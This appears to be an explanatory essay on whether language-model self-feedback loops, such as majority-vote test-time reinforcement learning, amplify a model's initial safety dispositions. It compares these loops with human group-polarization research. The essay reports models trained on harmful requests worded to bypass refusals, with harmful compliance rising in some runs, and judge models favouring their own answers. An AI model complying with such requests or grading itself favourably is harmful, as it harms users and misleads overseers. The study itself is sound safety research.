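# Does self-feedback push language models toward the extremes of their prior dispositions?

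## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A language model can give itself feedback by criticising a draft it has just written, grading several of its own attempts at a problem, or learning from answers that an earlier version of it gave. Developers use these feedback loops because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions have no answer key. The worry is that nothing in the loop corrects the model, so any leaning it started with might grow with each round. Similarly, groups of like-minded people often end a discussion with a more extreme view than they began with, which psychologists call group polarization. The question is whether self-feedback also makes a model's tendency to behave safely or harmfully more extreme.

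*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) shows what that could look like. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They didn't supply the right answers, but rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often to each prompt. On one collection of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 36% before training to 2% afterwards. In a separate run with a different collection, it rose from 82% to 94%. In both runs, training strengthened the model's initial tendency to refuse or comply.

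A push toward the extremes in both directions could produce these numbers, but so could several other things. Telling them apart requires some terms.

### Training a model on its own answers

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software draws one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. Sampling several answers means running the process several times. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word or fragment.

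The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training in which the developer supplies example texts and adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward may come from a person, an answer key, or the model itself.

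Khattar and colleagues studied test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which takes its reward from the model's own answers. For each prompt, the model produces a batch of answers, 64 in their runs, and a program finds the most frequent one. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) uses a picture of a hummingbird to show how this majority-vote reward can go wrong. If most of the model's samples say "bird", then "bird" earns 1 and the more exact "hummingbird" earns 0.

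A model's *disposition* is how often it shows a given behaviour on a stated set of prompts before the loop begins. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a disposition of 36% on one set and 82% on another, so it makes little sense to call the model safe or harmful without saying which prompts were used.

*Self-feedback* is any signal about a model's output that the same model produced, with no outside check. Usage varies. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, sorts feedback by source, separating the model's own feedback from that of other models, tools or knowledge sources, such as a code interpreter's error messages. Another survey, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), describes self-feedback as an evaluation followed by an update, and allows a broad sense that includes debates among different models. The narrow sense suits this question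 better, because a second model with different leanings is an outside check, though perhaps a weak one. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's remedy for the hummingbird problem also falls outside the narrow sense, because they add the score of a judge that they trained on labelled data, and the labels provide information that the vote lacks.

Self-feedback comes in three kinds of loop:

- In a *text loop* the model rereads, criticises or answers its own text and its weights stay fixed. Someone asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint to a landlord, then asks it five times over to reread the letter and improve it. The letter may get angrier each time, but the next user meets exactly the same model.
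- In an *imitation loop* a developer trains a model to copy outputs sampled from itself or its predecessor. A shop has its chatbot write ten thousand replies to customers and fine-tunes the next version on those replies.
- In a *selection loop* some of the model's outputs earn a reward, or a preference over others, from a signal that comes from the model. A homework app samples each algebra question 64 times and rewards the most common answer. TTRL belongs here.

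The last two are worth keeping apart because only the selection loop has a built-in push toward the more common behaviour. If a model replies politely 70% of the time, a perfect copy of it does too, whereas a majority vote over the same replies rewards only the polite ones. How close real copies come to perfect is an empirical question.

### A test for amplification

Amplification needs a point to move away from. The *neutral point* is the level of a behaviour that separates a leaning one way from a leaning the other way. Write s0 for the level before the loop, sT for the level after the last round, and n for the neutral point. Amplification then requires that sT − s0 has the same sign as s0 − n, or in one line:

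(sT − s0) × (s0 − n) > 0

With n at 50%, the run from 36% to 2% gives (−34) × (−14), and the run from 82% to 94% gives 12 × 32. Both products are positive, so both runs pass the test, which comes from research on human groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. They multiply each group's change in average attitude by +1 if the group started above 0.5 and by −1 if it started below, so positive values indicate polarization and negative values indicate moderation.

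Studies of language models often use a simpler rule. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the output of the last. A separate model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They count a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later is at least 15 points above the first trait-bearing model's score. The margin keeps scoring noise from being counted as an effect. The sign test needs a margin too, because without one it would count a change of a tenth of a point. But Roe and colleagues' rule has no neutral point, so it counts a rise from 10 to 30 as amplification, while the sign test with n at 50 counts the same rise as a move toward the middle. Neither rule is wrong, but results under the two are not interchangeable.

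Besides being amplified, the initial leaning can weaken over the rounds (*decay*) or stay the same, within the noise (*unchanged persistence*, which Roe and colleagues call maintenance).

*Drift* is harder to spot. Suppose a loop makes every model refuse more, whatever its starting point. Each model that began below 50% compliance will pass the sign test, and a researcher who tried only such models would report amplification every time. Researchers can catch this by starting some runs on each side of the neutral point and checking whether they move apart. In Khattar and colleagues' data, two models that started on the same side moved in opposite directions. On the collection where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 82% to 94%, the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct fell from 74% to 0%.

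Finally, a model can *collapse*, meaning its output becomes incoherent or uniform. A score for the trait alone won't detect this. One of Roe and colleagues' models ended up with nearly the maximum score for belief in luck, but its answers were mostly rows of lucky emojis. Similarly, a model that refuses every prompt with the same stock sentence will score perfectly on safety. Studies therefore need to measure both the behaviour and whether the model still works, using harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

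### Why the average is not enough

A disposition is an average over prompts, but the majority vote acts on one prompt at a time. Suppose three models each comply with 20% of harmful requests overall, and we train each with the majority-vote reward. For simplicity, assume that the number of votes is large and that training on one prompt does not affect behavior on other prompts.

| Model | Compliance on individual prompts | Average before | Average after |
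|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on every prompt | 20% | 0% |
| B | 100% on a fifth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |
| C | 60% on a third of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 33% |

Model A refuses four times out of five on every prompt, so refusal wins every vote and compliance disappears. Model B always gives the same kind of answer to a given prompt, so the vote is unanimous and there is nothing to reinforce. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the push on the winning answer, in the simplest version of the method, as f(1 − f), where f is the share of samples that agree with that answer. For Model B, f = 1 and the push is zero.

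Model C's leaning can correctly be described as either weaker or stronger. Its average rises from 20% to 33%, closer to a neutral point of 50%, so its leaning weakened by the sign test on the average. But on every prompt where its answers were mixed, it moved further in the direction it already leaned.

A claim that self-feedback amplifies a model's dispositions has to state whether it is about individual prompts or the average across prompts, because one can become more extreme while the other becomes less so. Psychologists ran into the same problem with groups fifty years ago. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the example of four people whose opinions, on a scale from −5 to +5, are +5, +2, +1 and −2. After a discussion, the person at −2 moves to 0 and the others don't change. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so the group has become more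 extreme, but the members' average distance from zero falls from 2.5 to 2.0, so the individuals have become less extreme on average.

The four real models tested in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) mostly resemble the imaginary model B. These were open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, and each gave 20 answers, at four temperatures, to each of 876 harmful prompts. A judge model sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of answer, and the rest got the same verdict all 20 times. A majority vote has most of its effect on the prompts with mixed answers. In the one model examined more closely, Llama 3.1 8B, instability depended heavily on topic. Nearly nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm requests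 were. A loop could therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal on copyright requests and hardly at all on self-harm, while the average showed only a modest shift in safety.

The assumption that each vote uses many samples also matters. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that fail because the model's most common answer is wrong from votes that fail because a small sample missed the most common answer. Only the second failure can push the model away from the answer it already favors on a prompt. If a model complies with a request 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples will favor compliance about 32% of the time.

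### Measurement traps

**Ceilings and floors.** A model that complies with 5% of requests can fall by only 5 points but rise by 95. On Luskin and colleagues' scale, the largest possible polarization is just under 0.5 and the largest possible moderation is just under 1, so a loop that scattered models at random would look like a moderating one. The 15-point rule has the same problem at the top, since a trait that starts above 85 can never qualify. One way to correct for this is to measure change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which treats a fall from 10% to 1% as equal to a fall from 50% to about 8%. Near the floor, however, the estimate rests on very few answers, since 1% of 100 prompts is a single harmful reply.

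Because of regression to the mean, anyone who picks out the most extreme cases with a noisy measurement will find them less extreme the next time, even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model complies with each of 876 prompts exactly half the time, and a researcher samples each prompt five times. About 27 prompts will show five compliances out of five by luck alone. If the researcher selects those as the model's "harmful prompts" and measures them again after a loop that has no effect, compliance will appear to have dropped from 100% to 50%. Researchers can control for this by taking a fresh baseline after the selection and measuring a copy of the model that did not go through the loop. The early polarization experiments had such controls, and Lamm and colleagues report that answering the questions twice without a discussion had no effect.

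The obvious neutral point on a percentage scale, 50%, is often a poor choice. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) complain in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* that the standard theories of group polarization give little guidance on where the reference point lies outside the laboratory, although the definition depends on it. For a majority vote, the mechanism suggests using the level at which the behaviour starts to win votes, which need not be 50%. Khattar and colleagues' program took the last word or word fragment of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win even when they are a minority. This may be why the smaller Qwen model went from 74% to 0%. Measured against the vote's own threshold, it might have been leaning toward refusal from the start. Choosing the neutral point after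 seeing the results could make them fit almost any theory, so it has to be derived from the mechanism before the run.

Cases where the model starts close to neutral need separate treatment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a psychological study, reserves "genuine polarization" for people who go from a moderate view to an extreme one, and calls the step from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". Similarly, a model that moves from 51% to 70% has acquired a leaning, which is weak evidence that self-feedback exaggerates existing leanings.

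Researchers usually have another model score the answers, and that model has biases too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all the anonymised answers. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. If such a model scores the results of its own feedback loop, a shift toward its own preferences will look like an improvement. Retraining the judge along with the model makes this worse, because the scoring standard then changes between the first measurement and the last.

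An outside judge is better but still not neutral. When Larsen replaced one judge with another on the same Llama answers, the share of unstable verdicts went from 32% to 27.3%. Khattar and colleagues used a separate safety classifier, LlamaGuard3-8B, and kept it fixed, so the scoring standard did not change during the experiment. The classifier could still miss the same problems as the models it judged, since it comes from the same family as three of the five they tested.

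## What the group polarization experiments found

The research on human groups began with Stoner's unpublished MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), which compared the risks people recommended on their own with the risks they recommended after a group discussion. The groups recommended more risk than the average of their members' opinions, although earlier work had led psychologists to expect them to settle near that average. The thesis set off a decade of experiments on what psychologists called the *risky shift*.

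### The risky shift

Many of these experiments used the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire, which describes 12 people who each have to choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger payoff. One of them is Mr. A, an electrical engineer with a wife and child, whose job is secure but modestly paid. A small new company offers him a higher salary and perhaps a share in the ownership, but the company may not survive. Respondents imagine advising Mr. A and tick the lowest chance of success at which he should accept the offer: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, or not at any odds. A lower answer means more tolerance for risk.

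Suppose five people answer 3, 5, 5, 5 and 7 on a scale where lower numbers mean more risk. Their average is 5. If they discuss the question and agree on 3, the group's decision is two points riskier than that average. Researchers can also ask everyone to answer again in private. If those answers average 4, the members' own opinions have moved one point toward risk.

Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, used 12 such dilemmas to test whether groups are more cautious than individuals, are more daring, or average their members' views. Groups were more daring, and people who did not discuss the dilemmas did not shift. Early experiments also found the shift in private answers that people gave two to six weeks after the discussion.

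One possible explanation was that people take more risks as they become familiar with a problem, whether or not they are in a group. An earlier experiment had suggested this, but Haaland, Pruitt and colleagues (1969), in *A Re-Examination of the Familiarization Hypothesis in Group Risk Taking*, tried to reproduce its result in five studies with 226 people at three universities and failed in all five.

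The name "risky shift" turned out to be wrong, because some dilemmas made groups more cautious. Frode Nordhøy reported cautious shifts in 1962, and Stoner studied them in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts in group decisions*. In work Stoner published in 1968, groups shifted toward whichever option, risky or safe, people normally favoured on that dilemma.

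Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) found shifts in both directions on a scale from 1 (risky) to 7 (cautious). On dilemmas where people leaned toward risk, the average fell from 2.42 before discussion to 1.67 after, a statistically significant change. On dilemmas where people leaned toward caution, it rose from 5.27 to 5.45, which was not statistically significant.

Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* describes Stoner's thesis as "now-discredited". The description fits the general claim that groups take more risks than individuals, but not the observation that discussion shifts decisions, which many later experiments replicated.

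### Attitudes, prejudice and politics

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni named the broader effect group polarization in 1969, after finding it in opinions unrelated to risk. They asked 140 male secondary-school students in France how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. The students answered alone on a scale from −3 to +3, then discussed each statement in a small group until they agreed on an answer. According to a 1973 review by Lamm and colleagues, the students' average opinion of de Gaulle, which was already favourable, rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their average opinion of Americans, which was already unfavourable, fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

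These changes are small on a scale that spans six points. But they go in opposite directions, with the same kind of participants and the same procedure, so a general drift toward approval or disapproval can't explain both.

David Myers and George Bishop (1970) sorted students by racial prejudice and had them discuss race relations with others who held similar views. On a scale from −9 to +9, the less prejudiced groups went from 2.94 to 3.41, while the prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and ended at −3.01. Regression to the mean would have moved both sets of students toward the middle. The statistical test compared the two shifts with each other, so it supports the claim that the gap widened, but not the stronger claim that each side moved outward by more than chance would explain. Myers studied the subject for years, and *Group Influence*, a list of his papers, includes experiments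 on pacifism, illegal behaviour and simulated juries.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) used a similar design to study party politics with 63 adults from Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative city, discussed the same issues in separate groups. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

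### Group decisions and private opinions

A group can reach a more extreme decision than its members' average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five people give Mr. A the answers 3, 3, 3, 7 and 9, which average 5. If the group decides by majority, its answer is 3, two points riskier than the average, though the two cautious members may still hold their original views.

In *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013) let groups talk freely before deciding how to respond to gifts and which lotteries to choose. In both tasks, the median member, whose preference was in the middle of the group's range when ranked in order, had a significant influence on the decision. When opinions are lopsided, the median differs from the average, so a group that follows its median will seem to shift away from its average. According to Simply Psychology, Dorwin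 Cartwright argued in 1971 that ordinary accommodation between people could produce the risky shift without any special group effect.

The possibility that a decision rule produced the change is a serious problem for the early evidence, since eight of the ten studies in Lamm and colleagues' review required the group to agree on an answer. In three of the eight, including Moscovici and Zavalloni's, each member then answered privately, and the change was still there. Myers and Bishop never asked for a consensus, so a decision rule could not have produced their result.

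People sometimes say things in public that they don't believe, and others may still see their private answers. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike in the Colorado experiment. So at least some of the effect is a real change in what people think, or in what they will say when nobody can identify them.

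Even a lasting change in the average private position may come mostly from dissenters who joined the majority. Lamm and colleagues thought this explained much of the effect, and they cite only one study in which individual positions, rather than group averages, became more extreme.

Some psychologists use *choice shift* for the difference between a group's decision and the average of its members' earlier positions, and *group polarization* for changes in the members' own attitudes. Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, uses *choice shift* for any change in the members' average after they interact, and *group polarization* for a change in the direction they already leaned. By his definitions, polarization is one kind of choice shift, and a group that moves back toward the middle has had a choice shift but has not polarized.

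### What predicted the direction

Psychologists predict that discussion will move a group further toward whichever side of the neutral point its members' average was already on. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, people estimate how likely a product is to reach a sales target, from 0 (no chance) to 8 (certain). If a group's median is 6 before discussion, its joint answer will usually be 7.

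The neutral point is easy to misplace, as the same example shows. The scale runs from 0 to 8, so its middle is 4, but the label "fifty-fifty" is at 5. A group at 4.5 leans toward success by the numbers but toward failure by the labels, so the forecast depends on which we use.

The averages that Lamm and colleagues collected can be used to test the forecast. Because the scales differ, the last two columns of the table below give the starting distance from the midpoint, and the further movement away from it, as percentages of the distance from the midpoint to the end of the scale.

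| What people judged | Before | After | Starting distance | Further movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle (−3 to +3) | 0.90 | 1.18 | 30% | 9% |
| Americans (−3 to +3) | −0.61 | −1.09 | 20% | 16% |
| Statements mostly seen as favourable to de Gaulle (1 to 7) | 5.53 | 5.91 | 51% | 13% |
| Statements mostly seen as unfavourable to de Gaulle (1 to 7) | 2.25 | 1.88 | 58% | 12% |
| A group the participants belonged to (−3 to +3) | −0.34 | −0.60 | 11% | 9% |
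| Dilemmas leaning toward risk (1 to 7) | 2.42 | 1.67 | 53% | 25% |
| Dilemmas leaning toward caution (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.45 | 42% | 6% |
| Teachers described favourably (0 to 10) | 8.88 | 9.05 | 78% | 3% |
| Teachers described unfavourably (0 to 10) | 2.16 | 1.63 | 57% | 11% |
| Social issues, mostly agree (1 to 11) | 3.26 | 2.47 | 55% | 16% |
| Social issues, mostly disagree (1 to 11) | 7.33 | 7.56 | 27% | 5% |

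All eleven averages moved further from the midpoint on the side where they started, as predicted. For the teachers, the "before" and "after" averages come from different people, those who hadn't had a discussion and those who had.

The shifts did not match the predicted sizes. Ratings of favourably described teachers started furthest from the midpoint but moved least, perhaps because they had little room left on the scale. Opinions about Americans started close to the midpoint and moved more than most.

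Teger and Pruitt (1967), in *Components of group risk taking*, and later Myers and Lamm (1976) compared items with one another and found that an item's average first answer predicted its average shift. Such a correlation can be strong even if the starting distance from the midpoint has no bearing on the size of the shift. Across the eleven rows of the table, the correlation is about 0.9 if we treat positions and shifts below the midpoint as negative, but close to zero if we ignore the signs and compare only distance and size. Nearly all of the predictive power comes from knowing which side of the midpoint the group is on. Eleven rows from different scales can't rule out a link between distance and size, but they do show that a high correlation doesn't prove one.

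The result also depends on whose average we use. Lamm and colleagues imagine 12 groups whose overall average rises from 0.82 to 1.15 after discussion, while one of them goes from −0.50 to −1.00. That group moved further in the direction it already favoured, which counts as polarization if we compare each group with its own starting point. But it moved against the direction the whole sample favoured, so it counts against polarization if we use the sample's average. The researchers note that it is easier to reach statistical significance with the first method. Myers and Bishop's study and the Colorado study largely avoid the problem, because the researchers put like-minded people together and so knew which way each group leaned.

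A group's average can also mispredict the direction of its shift. Suppose four people start at +1, +1, +1 and −5, for an average of −0.5. The usual forecast is that this group will become more negative. But if the dissenter moves toward the majority, to −2, the average rises to +0.25. The median, which stays at +1, would have been a better predictor. Lamm and colleagues mention this case as a rare exception. In mock juries, the median before deliberation predicted which way opinion moved, even when the jurors disagreed considerably.

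Those juries come from *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), a study of more than 500 mock juries and 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. They decided how severely to punish a company that had done harm. When jurors rated the severity of punishment on a scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as the polarization account predicts. When they set punitive damages in dollars, deliberation mostly raised the award above what the median juror had wanted. The paper attributes this to people finding it easier to argue persuasively for a higher award than for a lower one. Deliberation also made dollar awards less predictable.

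The juries' ratings showed amplification, but their awards showed something closer to upward drift. It is hard to say what leaning an award of $50,000 reflects, because a dollar scale has no upper limit and no obvious neutral point. Anyone who had studied only the awards might have concluded that juries are harsh, much as Stoner's early readers concluded that groups are reckless.

The neutral point can depend on which other groups members compare themselves with, so the same initial average can lead to different shifts. In an experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), groups that faced a riskier rival group moved toward caution, and groups that faced a more cautious rival moved toward risk. Groups that faced both kinds of rival stayed near their own starting average.

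### When groups moderate or barely move

The forecast is of little use for an evenly split group. If two members are at +3 and two are at −3, the average is zero and there is no leaning to amplify. If each pair moves one step toward the other, every member becomes more moderate but the average stays at zero. In general, shifts depend on the number of members and how alike they are, both of which Teger and Pruitt examined. A group in full agreement should not polarize either, since Moscovici and colleagues concluded in 1972 that polarization needs some difference of opinion as well as interaction. The strongest effects should therefore come from groups whose members lean the same way but not all to the same degree.

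Organized public deliberation often doesn't polarize people. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups with trained moderators and puts questions to experts. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, whose scoring method is the source of the sign test, examined 21 of these events and found no regular tendency to polarize. Their measure leaves more room for moderation than for polarization, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Participants in a Deliberative Poll hear the case against their own side even if no one in their group would have made it, whereas people in the Colorado groups had to rely mainly on neighbours who agreed with them.

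Familiarity also seems to weaken polarization. Established groups polarize less than newly formed ones, and groups polarize less on problems they know well. Most laboratory groups consist of people who have just met and are discussing a question they have never had to decide, so the experiments probably overstate how much a committee that has met every month for years polarizes.

Studies of online discussion have had mixed results. Sia and colleagues (2002) found that people polarized more when they were anonymous or could not see one another than when they met in person. Taylor and MacDonald (2002) set up a more realistic online discussion that lasted two weeks and found less polarization than they expected. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the realism or the longer period explains the different results.

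The size of the effect is hard to judge from the early literature alone. All ten published studies in Lamm and colleagues' review found that groups became more extreme. This could mean that the effect is reliable, or that it is weaker and researchers didn't publish the studies that failed to find it. The jury study is much larger than the early experiments and found the same pattern on its rating scale, so the effect is unlikely to be only a product of selective publication. The Colorado study is less helpful here because it covered 63 people in two hand-picked cities, which is weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere.

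Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single discussion, whereas a self-feedback loop may run for hundreds of rounds. The closest human parallel in this literature is a series of blackjack experiments by Blascovich, Ginsburg and Howe (1975), which Simply Psychology describes. Over 20 trials, people who played alone kept taking about the same level of risk, while groups tended to take more and more. This shows that a shift can keep growing after the first round, but 20 trials are too few to show whether it would eventually have levelled off.

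## Why discussion makes groups more extreme

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of group polarization, and they have different implications for self-feedback. If members become more extreme because they get new information from one another, a model that rereads its own text may get nothing new from it. If agreement alone makes people more extreme, a model might also become more extreme by rereading text that matches its existing leaning.

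Groups become more cautious on some dilemmas, so any explanation has to account for shifts toward both caution and risk. Diffusion of responsibility, an early favourite, holds that people take more risks in groups because nobody bears the blame alone, which can't explain a shift toward caution. It also doesn't easily explain a 1967 experiment in which Lamm had people listen to a discussion from another room or watch it through a two-way mirror. They shifted toward risk even though they had no group to share the blame with, as Hale (1984) points out in *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews these experiments.

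Persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory can both explain shifts in either direction, and their supporters spent much of the 1970s trying to refute each other.

### Hearing new arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory. It assumes that every issue has a pool of arguments, that each person knows only some of them, and that a person's opinion depends on the balance of the arguments they know. During a discussion, people share the arguments they know, but are swayed only by those they hadn't already considered. The theory predicts that a group will shift toward whichever side most of the newly heard arguments support. This is usually the side the members already favour, because when most of the arguments in the pool support one side, most of those each member knows tend to support it too.

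Suppose three friends are discussing whether Mr. A should take the risky job, and there are six arguments for taking it and three against. Each friend knows two arguments for and one against, and no two friends know the same one. If we count +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each argument against, everyone starts at +1. After they share their arguments, everyone knows all nine and is at +3. All three now favour taking the job more strongly, and this would happen even if none of them cared what the others thought.

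The result depends on what each member of the group knows. The three groups in the table below draw on the same pool and start with the same balance.

| What each of the three members knows | Balance before | Arguments the group voices | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for and one against, all different | +1 | 6 for, 3 against | +3 |
| The same two for and the same one against | +1 | 2 for, 1 against | +1 |
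| The same two for, and a different one against | +1 | 2 for, 3 against | −1 |

The second group doesn't change its view, because nobody hears anything new. The third group changes sides, because its members agree about the advantages of the job but each has thought of a different drawback.

A formula covers all three cases. Suppose argument i has a direction dᵢ (+1 or −1) and a persuasiveness wᵢ, and kᵢ of the group's m members already know it. If members voice everything they know, their average balance changes by

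Σ dᵢ × wᵢ × (m − kᵢ) / m

where the sum runs over every argument that at least one member knows. An argument that everyone knows adds nothing, because m − k is zero. An argument that nobody knows adds nothing either, because nobody voices it. All the movement comes from arguments that some members know and others don't.

Vinokur and Burnstein tested this idea in 1974 by asking people to write down arguments for both sides of a series of choice dilemmas. Most of the arguments favoured risk on dilemmas that normally produce risky shifts, and caution on dilemmas that normally produce cautious shifts. The proportion of risky arguments also correlated with people's own first answers. Arguments that every member of a group already knew did not persuade anyone. Vinokur and Burnstein used ratings of how persuasive the arguments were, and how widely people knew them, to predict the size of the shifts.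 Bishop and Myers also reported in 1974 that the number and direction of arguments predicted the size of the shift well, according to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995).

Counting arguments this way assumes that people respond to the surplus of arguments on one side, but they might respond to the proportion instead. In the first group in the table, two-thirds of the arguments each member knew were favourable both before and after the discussion, so someone who goes by the proportion would not have changed their mind. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness mattered. They concluded that a version of the theory based on a weighted average was incomplete, because it did not account for the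 effect of number. A person who hears more arguments of the same kind can therefore become more extreme even if the proportion stays the same.

Ebbesen and Bowers (1974) counted the risky and cautious arguments that people voiced in discussions of 12 dilemmas. The proportion of risky arguments correlated 0.83 with the shifts in opinion. This correlation alone doesn't show that the arguments caused the shifts, since people who are already changing their minds may start arguing for their new view. Experiments that control the arguments are better evidence. Ebbesen and Bowers also played people recorded discussions in which between 10% and 90% of the arguments favoured risk, and the proportion predicted both the direction and the size of the shift. Silverthorne (1971) had groups produce arguments for only one side. Cautious arguments produced cautious shifts on dilemmas that normally lead to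 risk, and risky arguments produced risky shifts on dilemmas that normally lead to caution. When the two kinds of argument were about equally common, people hardly moved.

A group that leans toward risk will become more cautious if it hears mostly cautious arguments, so the direction of the shift can vary even when the dilemma and the people are the same.

The theory is less clear about which arguments people will voice. Quillette's *conformity and the dangers of group polarization* (2019) describes groups choosing among candidates for a position. Members mentioned the good points of the eventual winner and the bad points of the losers, and kept quiet about the rest. Groups also spend much of their time on information that everyone already has. If members withhold awkward facts, the third group in the table might never hear its three drawbacks, so it would stay at +1 instead of changing sides.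 Repeating common knowledge leaves less time for new arguments, which should make any shift smaller.

### Learning where others stand

Social comparison theory doesn't need arguments at all. In Hale's account, its various versions share roughly these premises:

- People want to equal or exceed the average member of their group on whatever quality the question brings out, such as boldness or prudence.
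- They assume that they already do.
- Many of them are wrong, because they underestimate how far the others lean in the valued direction.
- When they see the others' answers, they discover the mistake and move to catch up or get ahead.

The theory therefore predicts that seeing other people's positions is enough to cause polarization. The psychologist Roger Brown, whom Brauer and colleagues quote, wrote that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree".

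One dilemma concerns Helen, who makes a comfortable living from pulp westerns and is considering writing a serious novel. A typical respondent would advise her to try if the chance of success were at least 4 in 10, but guesses that most other people would require 5 or 6 in 10. If the respondent then learns that the group's average is also 4 in 10, they realize that their answer was ordinary rather than bold. To be bolder than average, they now have to answer 3 in 10.

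Many studies have found this misjudgment. People's own answers tend to fall between what they think others would say and what they consider ideal. But Hale notes that the pattern appears only when people give their own answer before estimating others' answers, so it may partly reflect the order of the questions. The gap between people's own answers and their estimates of others' should also predict how far they shift, but correlational studies have found that it doesn't. Experiments that formed groups based on this gap had mixed results.

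A more direct test is to show people others' positions without any arguments. Teger and Pruitt (1967) did this and found a significant shift. Several other studies did too, but the shifts were about half as large as those after discussion, and at least four studies found no significant shift.

Lamm and Myers suggested in 1978 that this method hides part of the effect. Participants gave an answer, saw the others' answers and then answered again. Their first answer may have acted as a public commitment, and without a discussion they had no good excuse for changing it. Myers, Bach and Schreiber had already avoided this problem in 1974 by not asking for a first answer. Participants who saw a control group's answers gave more extreme answers than the control group did. Hale reports that studies of this kind consistently found shifts about as large as those that follow a discussion. Myers found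 in 1978 that seeing others' judgments made people riskier on risky dilemmas and more cautious on cautious ones.

Hale also describes a 1977 experiment in which Myers added a step to the procedure. A first group saw the control group's answers and polarized. Myers then showed the first group's answers to a second group. If everyone wants to be a little bolder than the group they see, the second group should have been the most extreme. It was more extreme than the control group but no more extreme than the first group.

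This result fits the idea that people shift because they correct a mistaken estimate of others' views. Once they have corrected it, they have no reason to move again. The result fits less well with the idea that people always want to be more extreme than others, which would produce an escalation with no obvious end. The experiment tested only one extra step, so the evidence is limited, but few human experiments have passed the output of one round of polarization on to another.

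### The dispute over which theory was right

People in a discussion normally learn each other's arguments and positions together, so researchers can't tell which of the two makes the group more extreme. They tried to separate the two by hiding one of them.

Clark, Crockett and Archer had people discuss the pros and cons of each option without revealing the odds they preferred. The shift was about as large as in an ordinary discussion. It may still have depended on people knowing each other's positions, because listeners can often guess a position from the arguments. For example, someone who praises Mr. A's new employer at length probably wants him to take the job.

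Burnstein and Vinokur (1973) tried to make such guesses unreliable. They told participants that some people in the group would have to argue for positions they didn't hold. In one experiment, everyone in fact argued for their own position. If the deception worked, listeners heard sincere arguments but couldn't tell what the speakers believed. The groups still polarized on all but one of the dilemmas.

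In another experiment, everyone had to argue for the mirror image of their own position, and everyone knew this. Participants could work out each other's true positions, but the arguments they heard favored the opposite side. On the cautious dilemmas combined, participants shifted toward risk, in line with the arguments, but they did not shift significantly on the risky dilemmas.

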